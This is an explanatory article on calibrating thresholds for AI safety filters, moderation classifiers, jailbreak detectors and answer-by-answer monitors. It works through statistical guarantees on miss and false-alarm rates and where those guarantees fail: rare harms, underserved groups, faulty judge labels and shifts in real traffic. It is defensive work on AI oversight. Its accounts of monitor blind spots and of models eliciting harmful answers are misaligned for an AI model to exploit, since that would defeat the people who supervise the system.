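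The choice of bound can matter as much as the amount of data. MAPIE gives several for losses between 0 and 1. The simplest, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed rate. With 1,000 requests and δ = 5%, that adds 3.9 percentage points, so even a calibration set with no misses could not support a tolerance of 1%. Bernstein's bound, which accounts for how much the losses vary, supports that tolerance only if there are no misses. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Schirmer and colleagues use for their monitors, allows up to three. These bounds also cover losses that come in degrees, but for plain misses the exact calculation gives a tighter bound from the same labels.

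The guarantee requires the calibration cases to be independent draws from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose the operator's staff wrote 50 attacks and a program reworded each 20 times. If the filter catches one version, it will probably catch the other 19. The 1,000 requests therefore provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones, and the binomial formula would overstate how confident the operator can be.

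*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) deals with this in a system that decides when a language model may answer without reasoning first. A program generates many test questions from templates, and all the questions from one template count as a single sample. With a 5% error target, the main model answered 24.5% of 8,359 test questions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. Of two smaller models, one could answer only 6.5% of the questions directly and the other could answer none.

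### What the stricter rule costs

Lowering λ adds a false alarm for each harmless request that scores between the new threshold and the old one. Suppose, for illustration, that harmless scores follow a bell curve and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted four standard deviations higher. This is a very good classifier, with an AUROC of 0.998. For each rule, the table gives the false-alarm rate at the average miss rate the rule produces.

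| Rule | Misses allowed in 1,000 | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% | False-alarm rate in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the observed rate | 10 | 1.10% | 58% | 4.4% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% | 4.7% |
| Exact binomial bound, δ = 5% | 4 | 0.50% | 3% | 7.7% |

The average true miss rate is (k + 1)/1,001, where k is the number of misses allowed. Setting the threshold so that the observed miss rate matches the tolerance therefore gives an average true miss rate above the tolerance. Conformal risk control corrects this while blocking few additional harmless requests. The exact bound blocks many more. If the chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, reducing the permitted misses from nine to four blocks about 30,000 more harmless requests a day and stops about five more harmful ones.

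The high-probability version also gives the operator confidence in the threshold actually in use. Whether that confidence is worth 30,000 blocked requests depends partly on how often the operator calibrates. If a company sets separate thresholds for hundreds of customers, or draws a fresh calibration set every week, its good and bad draws will average out, so an average guarantee describes its total number of misses well. An operator with a single threshold has only one draw, and if it is unlucky, all traffic passes through a poor threshold until someone recalibrates. The high-probability version is also the better choice if a law or contract sets 1% as a maximum, because the average version would leave nearly half of such operators in breach.

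### Learn then Test: error rates that move both ways

Some error rates can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. For example, an operator may care about the share of allowed requests that are harmful, since this is what staff see when they review allowed traffic. In the example with fifteen invented requests, this share is zero at λ = 0.30. It jumps to one in seven just above 0.30, falls to one in nine at 0.50 as more harmless requests get through, and rises to one in five just above 0.55. Conformal risk control and the confidence-bound method both need an error rate that moves in only one direction, so neither applies directly to this share.

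Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a separate hypothesis. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, state the hypothesis that its true error rate is above α.
3. Calculate a p-value from the calibration data. This is an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few errors if the hypothesis were true.
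4. Reject hypotheses by a method that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ. The thresholds whose hypotheses fall are safe to use.

For misses, the p-value is the binomial probability from the 1,000-request example, P(Bin(1000, 0.01) ≤ k). Four misses give 0.029 and five give 0.066.

The fourth step matters because the more thresholds an operator tests, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 candidates and δ = 5%, each p-value has to be at most 0.0005, so the operator can allow only one miss in 1,000. Fixed-sequence testing allows up to four, the same as the exact confidence bound. The operator fixes an order in advance, usually from the safest threshold to the riskiest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The cut-offs for the calibrated judges in the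 previous section were also tested in order, starting with the strictest.

Because testing stops at the first failure, the operator can safely test each threshold at the full 5%. The operator can approve a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the error rate falls again further along the order. But if testing stops at that first bad threshold, the operator will miss any good ones beyond it. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points along the order and dividing δ among them.

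Once the procedure has approved a set of thresholds, the operator may choose any of them, even by using the same calibration data to find the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. The guarantee covers the whole set at once, so reusing the data does not weaken it. If the set is empty, the procedure returns no threshold.

An average guarantee is also possible for a share of this kind. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer a question only when their uncertainty is low enough, and limits the share of wrong answers among those given. It accepts a threshold if the number of wrong answers on the calibration set, plus one, is at most α times the number of answers given. With 100 answers and α = 5%, this rule allows four wrong answers, while an exact binomial test with δ = 5% allows one.

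Wang and colleagues report that their method lets through more correct answers than methods based on confidence bounds, with a gain of 9% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They call the older methods overly conservative. That is fair if the user wants a guarantee that holds on average across calibration sets, but much of the gain comes from giving up the guarantee for a particular calibration set. Keeping that guarantee means letting through fewer correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the older methods are inefficient at what they were designed to do.

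### Limiting both kinds of error

A guarantee on the miss rate does not limit false alarms. A filter that blocks every request has no misses. A classifier that assigns scores at random can also meet a 1% limit on misses, but only by blocking about 99% of harmless requests. An operator therefore needs to check the false-alarm rate before using a calibrated threshold, and may want to set a formal limit on it too.

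When there are two limits, the operator tests the hypothesis that a threshold breaks at least one of them. The operator computes a p-value for each limit, one from harmful calibration requests and the other from harmless ones, and uses the larger to test the hypothesis. If the threshold breaks a limit, the p-value for that limit is at most δ with probability at most δ. The larger p-value can be that small only if both are, so the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is also at most δ, and the operator does not have to divide δ between the limits.

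The order of testing is harder to choose when the operator limits false alarms as well as misses. With a limit on misses alone, the operator can start at the lowest threshold, which is certain to pass if any does. With both limits, the lowest threshold blocks too much and the highest misses too much, so a sequence that starts at either end fails its first test and stops.

Calibration is harder when a filter has more than one setting. Suppose the chatbot has two classifiers, blocks a request if either one flags it, and has 50 candidate thresholds for each. Under the Bonferroni correction, each of the 2,500 combinations would need a p-value of at most 0.00002. In the 1,000-request example, even zero misses gives a p-value of 0.00004, so no combination could pass.

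*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that solves both problems by splitting the calibration data in two. On the first part, the operator looks for the Pareto frontier, the combinations that no other combination beats on every measure at once. The operator ranks these by how likely they seem to meet all the limits, then tests them in that order on the second part, stopping at the first failure. The search can use the first part freely because the tests don't use it. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues developed the method to reduce the computation language models need, with three settings that control how much a model may skip. The user limits the loss of accuracy, and the method looks for the combination that needs the least computation within that limit.

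Splitting the data lowers the share of misses an operator can allow. An operator who keeps 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests for the second part can allow only one miss among them, compared with four in the full set. No procedure can meet limits that the classifier can't support. In the bell-curve illustration, a true miss rate of 1% comes with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, so an operator who wants at most 1% misses and at most 3% false alarms needs a better classifier.

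### Monitoring an answer while the model writes it

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor checks an answer at every step, so each step is another chance for a false alarm. They account for this by treating the whole answer as one calibration case. Their scores measure safety, so a safe answer causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ. Calibrating on the lowest score of each safe answer therefore limits the false-alarm rate for complete answers, provided that future answers resemble the calibration ones, including in length.

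Their July 2026 study compares two ways of setting this single threshold, conformal risk control and an upper confidence bound, with a more elaborate method called e-valuator. At each step, e-valuator estimates how much more probable the scores so far would be for a wrong answer than for a correct one. Its "anytime" version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. If the ratio were exact, at most a share α of correct answers would trigger the alarm, however long they ran. A second version, e-valuator-PAC, instead sets its cut-off using additional held-out correct answers.

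The first experiment used MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, solved 26%. A separate model, trained to judge each step of a solution, provided the score. Two more experiments were about harmful content. One used conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, scored by Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The other used FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, scored by a small model trained on that collection to detect harm in each token (a word or part of a word).

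All the methods kept false alarms within the tolerance, except that e-valuator-anytime exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. This is probably because its guarantee applies to the exact ratio, while the program has to estimate the ratio from data. The PAC version, which sets its cut-off on the estimated ratios, stayed within its limits.

The simple thresholds sacrificed little performance. On the mathematics problems, e-valuator-anytime detected the most wrong solutions at low tolerances, but partly because it exceeded the limit. The upper confidence bound and e-valuator-PAC detected similar shares, and conformal risk control detected somewhat more than the upper confidence bound, as expected from its looser guarantee. E-valuator-PAC did best on the harmful conversations, and the two simple thresholds did best on FineHarm.

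The simple thresholds also triggered alarms earlier in all three experiments. On the mathematics problems, the alarms came about halfway through a wrong solution, while the e-valuator methods took much longer. When the content is harmful, an earlier alarm means the user sees less of it before the system stops.

The score affected detection more than the method did. The monitors detected nearly all harmful answers on FineHarm, with a classifier trained for the task, but detection stayed below 80% on the provoked conversations, with the general classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the step-by-step judge for Mistral's solutions with a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the model's own probability for its least likely token in each step. At a false-alarm tolerance of about 30%, the monitors that used the judge caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those that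 used the token probability caught about half, even though both had a valid guarantee on false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the thresholds to limit missed errors instead. The method kept misses within the tolerance, but strict limits led to many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. They know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on misses, and e-valuator can limit only false alarms. An operator who buys a monitor with a "guaranteed error rate" should therefore find out which error the guarantee covers.

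### Calibrated thresholds for moderation and agent safety

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested Learn then Test in October 2026 on fast models that return a probability instead of text. Two of the six datasets cover prompt moderation, one covers attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions, and one contains records of AI agents' actions, some of them unsafe. The other two cover document search. On the safety datasets, the models had to allow or block every item without consulting a human, and the limit applied to the share of harmful items among those allowed.

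They compared three ways of choosing the threshold on 47 pairs of model and dataset, at six tolerances from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings. The first rule sets the threshold equal to the tolerance. This would be safe if the scores were calibrated probabilities, since items that score below 0.05, for example, would then be harmful less than 5% of the time. The second rule picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the limit on the calibration data. The third is Learn then Test with δ = 10%.

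| Rule | Settings with a measurable result | Exceeded the limit on test data | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to tolerance | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 points | 73.26 points |
| Best on calibration data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 points | 8.57 points |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 points | 3.47 points |

The second rule exceeded the limit about half the time, as the tuned rule did for judges, but usually only by a little. When the first rule exceeded the limit, it did so by far more. On one moderation dataset with a tolerance of 15%, one model using the first rule allowed 95.3% of harmless prompts, but 60.9% of all the prompts it allowed were harmful. The first rule could also be too strict. On another dataset, a different model allowed only 68.7% of harmless prompts under this rule, compared with 96.8% under Learn then Test, which stayed within the limit.

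Learn then Test's failure rate was low partly because it returned no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. At a tolerance of 5%, it found one for only 10 of the 47 pairs. When it finds none, an operator has to block everything, find a better classifier or collect more labels. More labels can help because a strict tolerance requires a minimum number of allowed calibration items, even when none of them is harmful. On the agent records, it found a threshold for three of seven models at a tolerance of 15%. The best of these, a small model that Messoudi and Mansar had trained further on similar data, allowed 89.3% of the safe records, and 14.6% of the records it allowed were unsafe.

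The 7.8% is consistent with δ = 10%, but it does not directly test the guarantee. Many of the settings share the same data, and in a test set of 250 to 1,050 items, a sound threshold can exceed the limit by chance, or an unsound one can stay within it.

The choice of error rate also makes these results hard to transfer to a public chatbot. About half the items in the datasets were harmful, or relevant in the case of document search. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that allows everything already keeps the harmful share of allowed requests at 0.1%, well below even the 5% tolerance. In the bell-curve illustration with a million requests a day, a miss rate of 1% means about one harmful request in every 95,000 allowed. An operator who limits the harmful share of allowed requests would have to set the tolerance near that level to get the same protection.

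## What does a calibrated threshold leave unprotected even if nothing changes?

If the chatbot's traffic never changes, every future request comes from the same source as the calibration data, and the guarantee holds. But it covers only one error rate, averaged over all users and measured with whatever labels the operator had. The amount of labeled data also limits how strict the guarantee can be. To guarantee at most one harmful request in every 95,000 allowed, for example, an operator would need to label about 285,000 allowed requests and find no harmful ones among them.

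### Harms too rare to appear in the calibration set

That number comes from asking how easily a bad filter could look perfect. If a filter's true miss rate is α and the harmful test requests are independent, it catches n of them in a row with probability (1 − α)^n. The operator wants that probability to be at most δ:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 5%, n is roughly 3/α. The last column below applies when one request in a thousand is harmful and the operator finds harmful requests by reviewing traffic at random.

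| Highest acceptable miss rate | Harmful requests needed, with no misses | Requests to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 3 billion |

The average guarantee of conformal risk control needs 1/α − 1 cases, about a third as many as a high-probability guarantee. For a tolerance of one in a million, that is still 999,999 cases. With 1,000 harmful requests, we can't guarantee a tolerance below 0.3% with high probability, however good the classifier is. Setting λ below the lowest calibration score may reduce misses further, but we can't tell from the data by how much.

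These figures are minimums, because a single miss raises the number of requests needed for a 1% tolerance from 299 to 473. Even a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, has only a 22% chance of passing the test by catching all 299 requests.

Engineers have also met this problem in life-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, for which a typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Running one such system until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

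Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would take only 1.3 years to test if each test took a tenth of a second. A chatbot filter has a similar advantage because it can score requests much faster than people send them. But Butler and Finelli note that someone must also decide whether each answer was right. For the filter, this means confirming that each test request is harmful, which takes far longer than scoring it.

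Fixing every fault that testing reveals doesn't solve the problem either. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) followed the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, even by combining several kinds of evidence.

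The requirements were reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it meets this benchmark. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that demonstrating reliability for deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need decades or even centuries to drive that far.

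Using two filters reduces the testing needed only if their misses are independent. If they are, and each filter misses one harmful request in a thousand, both will miss the same request only once in a million. The operator could then test each filter on about 3,000 harmful requests instead of 3 million. But a cleverly disguised request may fool both. Butler and Finelli reject the same reasoning for separately written programs that back each other up, because experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Without that assumption, the operator still needs 3 million cases to check how often the two filters fail together.

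### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller tests

Apart from proof, the main way to deal with rare failures is to extrapolate from tests of a practical size. Recent work mostly concerns how often a language model misbehaves rather than how often a filter misses, but the statistical problem is the same.

A model can answer the same request differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a request's elicitation probability, which is the share of its answers that show the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a request whose first answer was safe may still produce a harmful one on one attempt in 10,000.

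Jones and colleagues then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of requests. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of that probability by the same constant. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10^−4 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. The constant is then three quarters, so the forecast is 10^−2.25, or about one in 180, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, and about one in 50 for the riskiest of 100,000.

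They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for the riskiest request, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

That accuracy is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it isn't a guarantee. The method has no δ to limit the chance of forecasting too low, and it relies on the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of requests.

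Other researchers try to measure low probabilities directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer to correct for the alteration. This lets them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also showed that testing one answer per query can miss most of the queries that can produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they sampled one answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording could shift a query's probability of producing a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one query may not apply even to a paraphrase.

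Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues divide a rare event into a series of more common ones in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer, they find prompts that produce fairly long answers, search near those for prompts that produce longer ones, and repeat. If a tenth of the cases at each of four stages reach the next level, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations. It suits behaviour that comes in degrees, as length does, because the prompts found at one stage have to help find those for the next. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

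*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches by using precise estimates for single events as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that their results on a small set of tasks give a better forecast of their worst result on a large set.

All of these methods replace some of the missing data with an assumption about either the shape of the tail or which inputs matter. An operator who needs a guarantee should state the strictest tolerance that the labelled cases support, and treat estimates for stricter tolerances as reasons to add other safeguards.

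### An acceptable average with a few disasters in it

A miss rate counts every miss equally. Conformal risk control can instead limit an average loss that reflects how much harm each miss causes, but many small harms and a few disasters can have the same average.

Suppose the operator tries two filters on 1,000 harmful requests. Filter A misses 200 minor ones, each with a loss of 0.1. Filter B misses only 20, but each has a loss of 1. Both filters have an average loss of 0.02 per request.

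Tail-risk control limits only the average loss over the worst cases, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The worst 5% of 1,000 requests is 50 requests. For filter A, all 50 have a loss of 0.1, so the average is 0.1. For filter B, 20 have a loss of 1 and 30 have none, so the average is 0.4. With a limit of 0.2 on this average, A passes and B fails.

The operator can enforce such a limit with ordinary conformal risk control. For any fixed level t,

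average of the worst 5% ≤ t + (average excess of the loss over t) / 0.05,

where the excess is zero for losses below t. The operator picks t before looking at the data, for instance 0.1. To keep the tail average at or below 0.2, the average excess must then be at most 0.005. A disaster with a loss of 1 has an excess of 0.9, and a loss of 0.1 has none. With 1,000 calibration requests, conformal risk control therefore permits up to four such disasters. Filter A passes and filter B, with 20, fails. This is an average guarantee; an upper confidence bound on the excess would give the high-probability version.

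*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (2026) handles a wider family of limits, which give more weight to larger losses. One of them combines 95% of the overall average with 5% of the average over the worst tenth of cases. For the two filters, that mixture gives 0.024 for A and 0.029 for B, a small difference given that B let through 20 disasters and A none. An operator mainly worried about disasters should give the worst tenth much more weight.

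The method uses random numbers to compute an upper bound on the weighted loss many times, and accepts a threshold if enough of the bounds meet the tolerance. Its proofs assume an idealised source of random numbers, which the program only approximates. The stated failure probability covers only the program's random draws, so more draws cannot make up for a calibration set that happens to contain none of the disasters that will occur later.

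Tail limits also need a lot of data, because most of the calibration set isn't in the tail. A limit on the worst 5% of 1,000 requests uses 50 of them, and a limit on the worst 0.1% uses one. If severe harms form a clear category, it may be simpler to set a separate limit on their miss rate. A 1% limit on that rate would need at least 299 severe examples.

### Groups that bear most of the errors

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests are in English and 100 are in a language the classifier handles badly. The filter misses one request in English and nine in the other language. The overall miss rate is 1%, but in the second language it is 9%.

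If a group makes up a share π of the cases, an overall error rate of α allows an error rate of up to α/π within the group. For example, a group that makes up 10% of harmful requests could have a miss rate of 10% without breaking an overall tolerance of 1%. If the group makes up less than 1% of harmful requests, the system could miss all of them and still meet that tolerance.

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in records of 123 lung-cancer patients, 28 of whom died within 24 months. For each patient, their system returned a set of possible outcomes (survival, death or both). It cleared a patient without human review only if the set contained survival alone. The tolerance for coverage errors, where the set left out the true outcome, was 10%.

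With the original scores from a model based on clinical data, every patient went to review. Li and colleagues then shifted the scores so that their average matched the death rate in a separate group of patients, and calibrated again. Only 42.5% of patients now went to review, and coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But on average the system cleared 39% of the patients who died within 24 months, and these patients accounted for nearly all the coverage errors. The overall guarantee allowed this because it tolerates errors on 10% of all patients, which, with a death rate of 22.8%, could include up to 44% of those who died.

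A second model, based on features of medical images, cleared 41% of the patients who died, with or without the shift in scores. Using a single threshold for all patients was therefore enough to cause the problem. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from 200 random splits of the same 123 patients and varied widely between splits.

The usual remedy is group-wise calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each group using that group's cases. When Li and colleagues calibrated deaths and survivals separately, the clinical model cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to review.

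One reason was a lack of data. At a 10% tolerance, the method needs at least nine deaths in the calibration set before it can rule out death for anyone. The 31 calibration patients included about seven deaths on average. With 61 calibration patients, nearly every split had enough deaths, but 85% of patients still went to review. This suggests that overlap between the two groups' scores also contributed, although Li and colleagues emphasize the shortage of deaths.

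The chatbot operator already avoids this form of the problem by calibrating the miss rate on harmful requests alone. Protecting ten language groups as well would take at least 299 harmful requests in each, or 2,990 in all. If the operator wants 95% confidence that all ten thresholds meet the tolerance at once, dividing δ by ten raises the minimum to 528 per group. Defining groups by a combination of language, age and topic quickly increases their number, and examples are hardest to find for the smallest groups.

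Separate thresholds also require the system to know which group each user belongs to, and some users may object to being treated differently. The operator can avoid both problems by applying the lowest of the ten thresholds to everyone. All ten groups then have their protection against misses, but users in every group face more false alarms.

The guarantee can't usefully be extended to every individual request without further assumptions. Most requests are unique, so the calibration set contains no exact match for them. Any one of them could be an exception that the filter always misses, however well it performs on the data. A method that guarantees a 1% miss rate for every possible request, whatever the data are like, has to treat each request as a possible exception, so it blocks almost everything.

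In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this type for predictions of a number, such as a patient's blood pressure. If people's characteristics vary continuously, a method that guarantees its error rate for every individual must return ranges that are infinitely wide on average. They also considered guaranteeing the error rate for every group above a certain size, without specifying the groups. They showed that little improves on the obvious solution of tightening the overall tolerance. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of harmful requests, the operator would need an overall tolerance of 0.01%, which would require about 30,000 harmful requests with no misses.

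An operator who assumes that similar requests have similar miss rates can do better. The guarantee is then only as good as that assumption.

### Labels that are wrong or measure something else

Calibration treats the labels as correct. If an AI judge supplies them, the guarantee covers only the requests that the judge labels harmful. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful requests, and the judge labels 900 of them harmful. The filter misses nine of the 900, so its measured miss rate is 1%. The other 100 are disguised well enough that the judge labels them harmless, and the filter misses 60 of those. The true miss rate is 6.9%. A larger sample labelled by the same judge would not reveal the higher rate.

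Labelling mistakes in the other direction make the filter too strict. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 calibration requests (2%) are harmless but labelled harmful, and have the lowest scores. The exact binomial rule with δ = 5% still sets λ at the fifth-lowest score, which belongs to one of these harmless requests, so a 2% labelling error is enough to determine where a 1% threshold goes.

Estimates of rare events are especially sensitive to false labels. Angell and colleagues used an AI judge that scores answers from 0 to 1, and counted answers scoring 0.75 or above as harmful, so their results depend on a threshold too. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model given 10,000 attempts at each query would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of queries, not far below the 74% they found for Llama-3.1-8B.

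Another result makes this explanation less likely. For a different model, Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of queries produced an answer the judge labelled harmful. If the judge's mistakes were spread evenly over queries, it can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The judge would have to be much less accurate on Llama's answers for its mistakes to explain the 74%.

Having people check the judge would address this, but a strict tolerance requires many human labels. An operator with a 1% tolerance could allow 0.5% for misses on harmful requests the judge recognises and 0.5% for harmful requests it overlooks. To confirm the second figure with 95% confidence, reviewers would need 598 harmful requests found without the judge's help, and the judge would have to recognise every one. Calibrating directly on human labels would take only 299 harmful requests. An AI judge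 is more useful for comparing classifiers or finding obvious failures than for supporting a 1% guarantee.

Even accurate labels may describe a proxy, something easier to measure than the harm itself. In most of their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would write one specific sentence or keyword. A model could give the same instructions in other words, and an answer could contain the keyword but still be unusable. They partly addressed this with a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. Their forecasts remained accurate, but they were still measuring the presence of a keyword, not harm. An operator who relies on a proxy should have experts check a random sample of cases for actual harm, including cases that the proxy marks as safe.

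Missing outcomes can also distort the labels. Li and colleagues began with 211 patients and dropped those with incomplete data or an unknown outcome at 24 months, which left 123 patients. If the patients they dropped had a different risk of death, the calibrated error rates would not apply to everyone a hospital treats.

### Coverage, deferral and errors in the cases acted on

Many conformal methods guarantee coverage, which is how often the set of answers includes the true one. When a system passes uncertain cases to people, its operator also cares how many cases it passes on and how often it is wrong when it acts alone. Two systems with the same coverage can differ greatly on both. In this invented example, each system acts alone when its set contains a single answer and passes the case on when the set contains both possible answers.

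| Of 1,000 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True answer missing from the set | 50 | 50 |
| Passed to a person | 800 | 0 |
| Decided by the system alone | 200 | 1,000 |
| Error rate among those decisions | 25% | 5% |

Both systems have 95% coverage. System A lists both possibilities in every case it passes on, so it always includes the true answer there, and all of its errors fall in the 200 cases it decides.

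*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) explains why calibration can guarantee coverage but not other rates, such as how often the system defers. Coverage depends only on how a new case's score ranks among the calibration scores, and exchangeability makes every rank equally likely. The deferral rate depends on how many cases fall between the thresholds, which varies between classifiers.

His remedy is a second set of labelled cases, the audit set, which the operator doesn't use to choose the thresholds. After fixing the thresholds, the operator runs the system on the audit set and counts how often each combination of answer set and true label occurs. The operator uses these counts to estimate the deferral rate, the error rate among decided cases and other rates, each with a margin of error. For example, if the system decides 400 audit cases alone and gets eight wrong, the observed error rate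 is 2%, and the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3.6%. Zwart also gives wider ranges for the rates an operator will see over a limited number of future cases, since those cases vary by chance too.

An operator who adjusts the thresholds after a disappointing audit result needs either fresh audit data or a statistical correction for comparing several settings. Learn then Test can directly limit the error rate among decided cases if that is the only concern.

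Labelled cases used for calibration can't also be used for the audit. When Li and colleagues increased their calibration set from 31 patients to 61, they had 31 left for the audit, about seven of whom had died.

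## What happens when users, models or agents change after calibration?

Every guarantee described so far assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Under distribution shift, when this assumption fails, a fixed threshold's error rates can change without any visible sign. In the bell-curve illustration, the threshold that misses 1% of harmful requests blocks 4.7% of harmless ones. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC at 0.998 but changes these error rates. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the filter blocks 12% of harmless requests. If every score falls by that much instead, it misses 3.4% of harmful ones.

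Such a change can happen because different people start using the system, an update replaces the model that produces the scores, or an AI agent starts to act differently.

### Real users in place of curated prompts

A developer who has no traffic yet may calibrate on a ready-made collection of prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how such a threshold performs on real users' prompts. They studied five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce something it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors use a language model's internal computations, and the fifth measures perplexity, or how improbable a prompt's wording is.

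They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied these thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages people sent to a chatbot. Finally, they recalibrated on other ToxicChat messages and counted how many jailbreaks the detectors still caught, averaged over twelve families of attack. The ranges below cover four open chat models.

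| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Jailbreaks caught, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK (compares a prompt with stored examples) | 11.6–27.2% | 55–74% |
| Linear probe (simple trained classifier) | 12.4–19.8% | 40–71% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 7.8–30.4% | 35–70% |
| HiddenDetect (reads hidden states) | 2.6–9.8% | 9–53% |
| Perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 12–25% |

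With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. The small sample wasn't the main cause, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. Dolly prompts score lower than real messages, so a threshold that suits them is too low for a chatbot's users. On WildChat, a second collection of real messages, the Dolly thresholds produced false alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds calibrated on one real collection worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

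Recalibration brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell. On Llama-2, the linear probe caught 95% of jailbreaks with the Dolly threshold but 71% with the new one. On Vicuna, another of the chat models, its detection rate dropped from 77% to 40%. The probe was still as good as before at telling jailbreaks from ordinary messages. The higher detection rates had come with false-alarm rates of 16% to 20% on real messages, so an operator with a 5% limit could not have achieved them.

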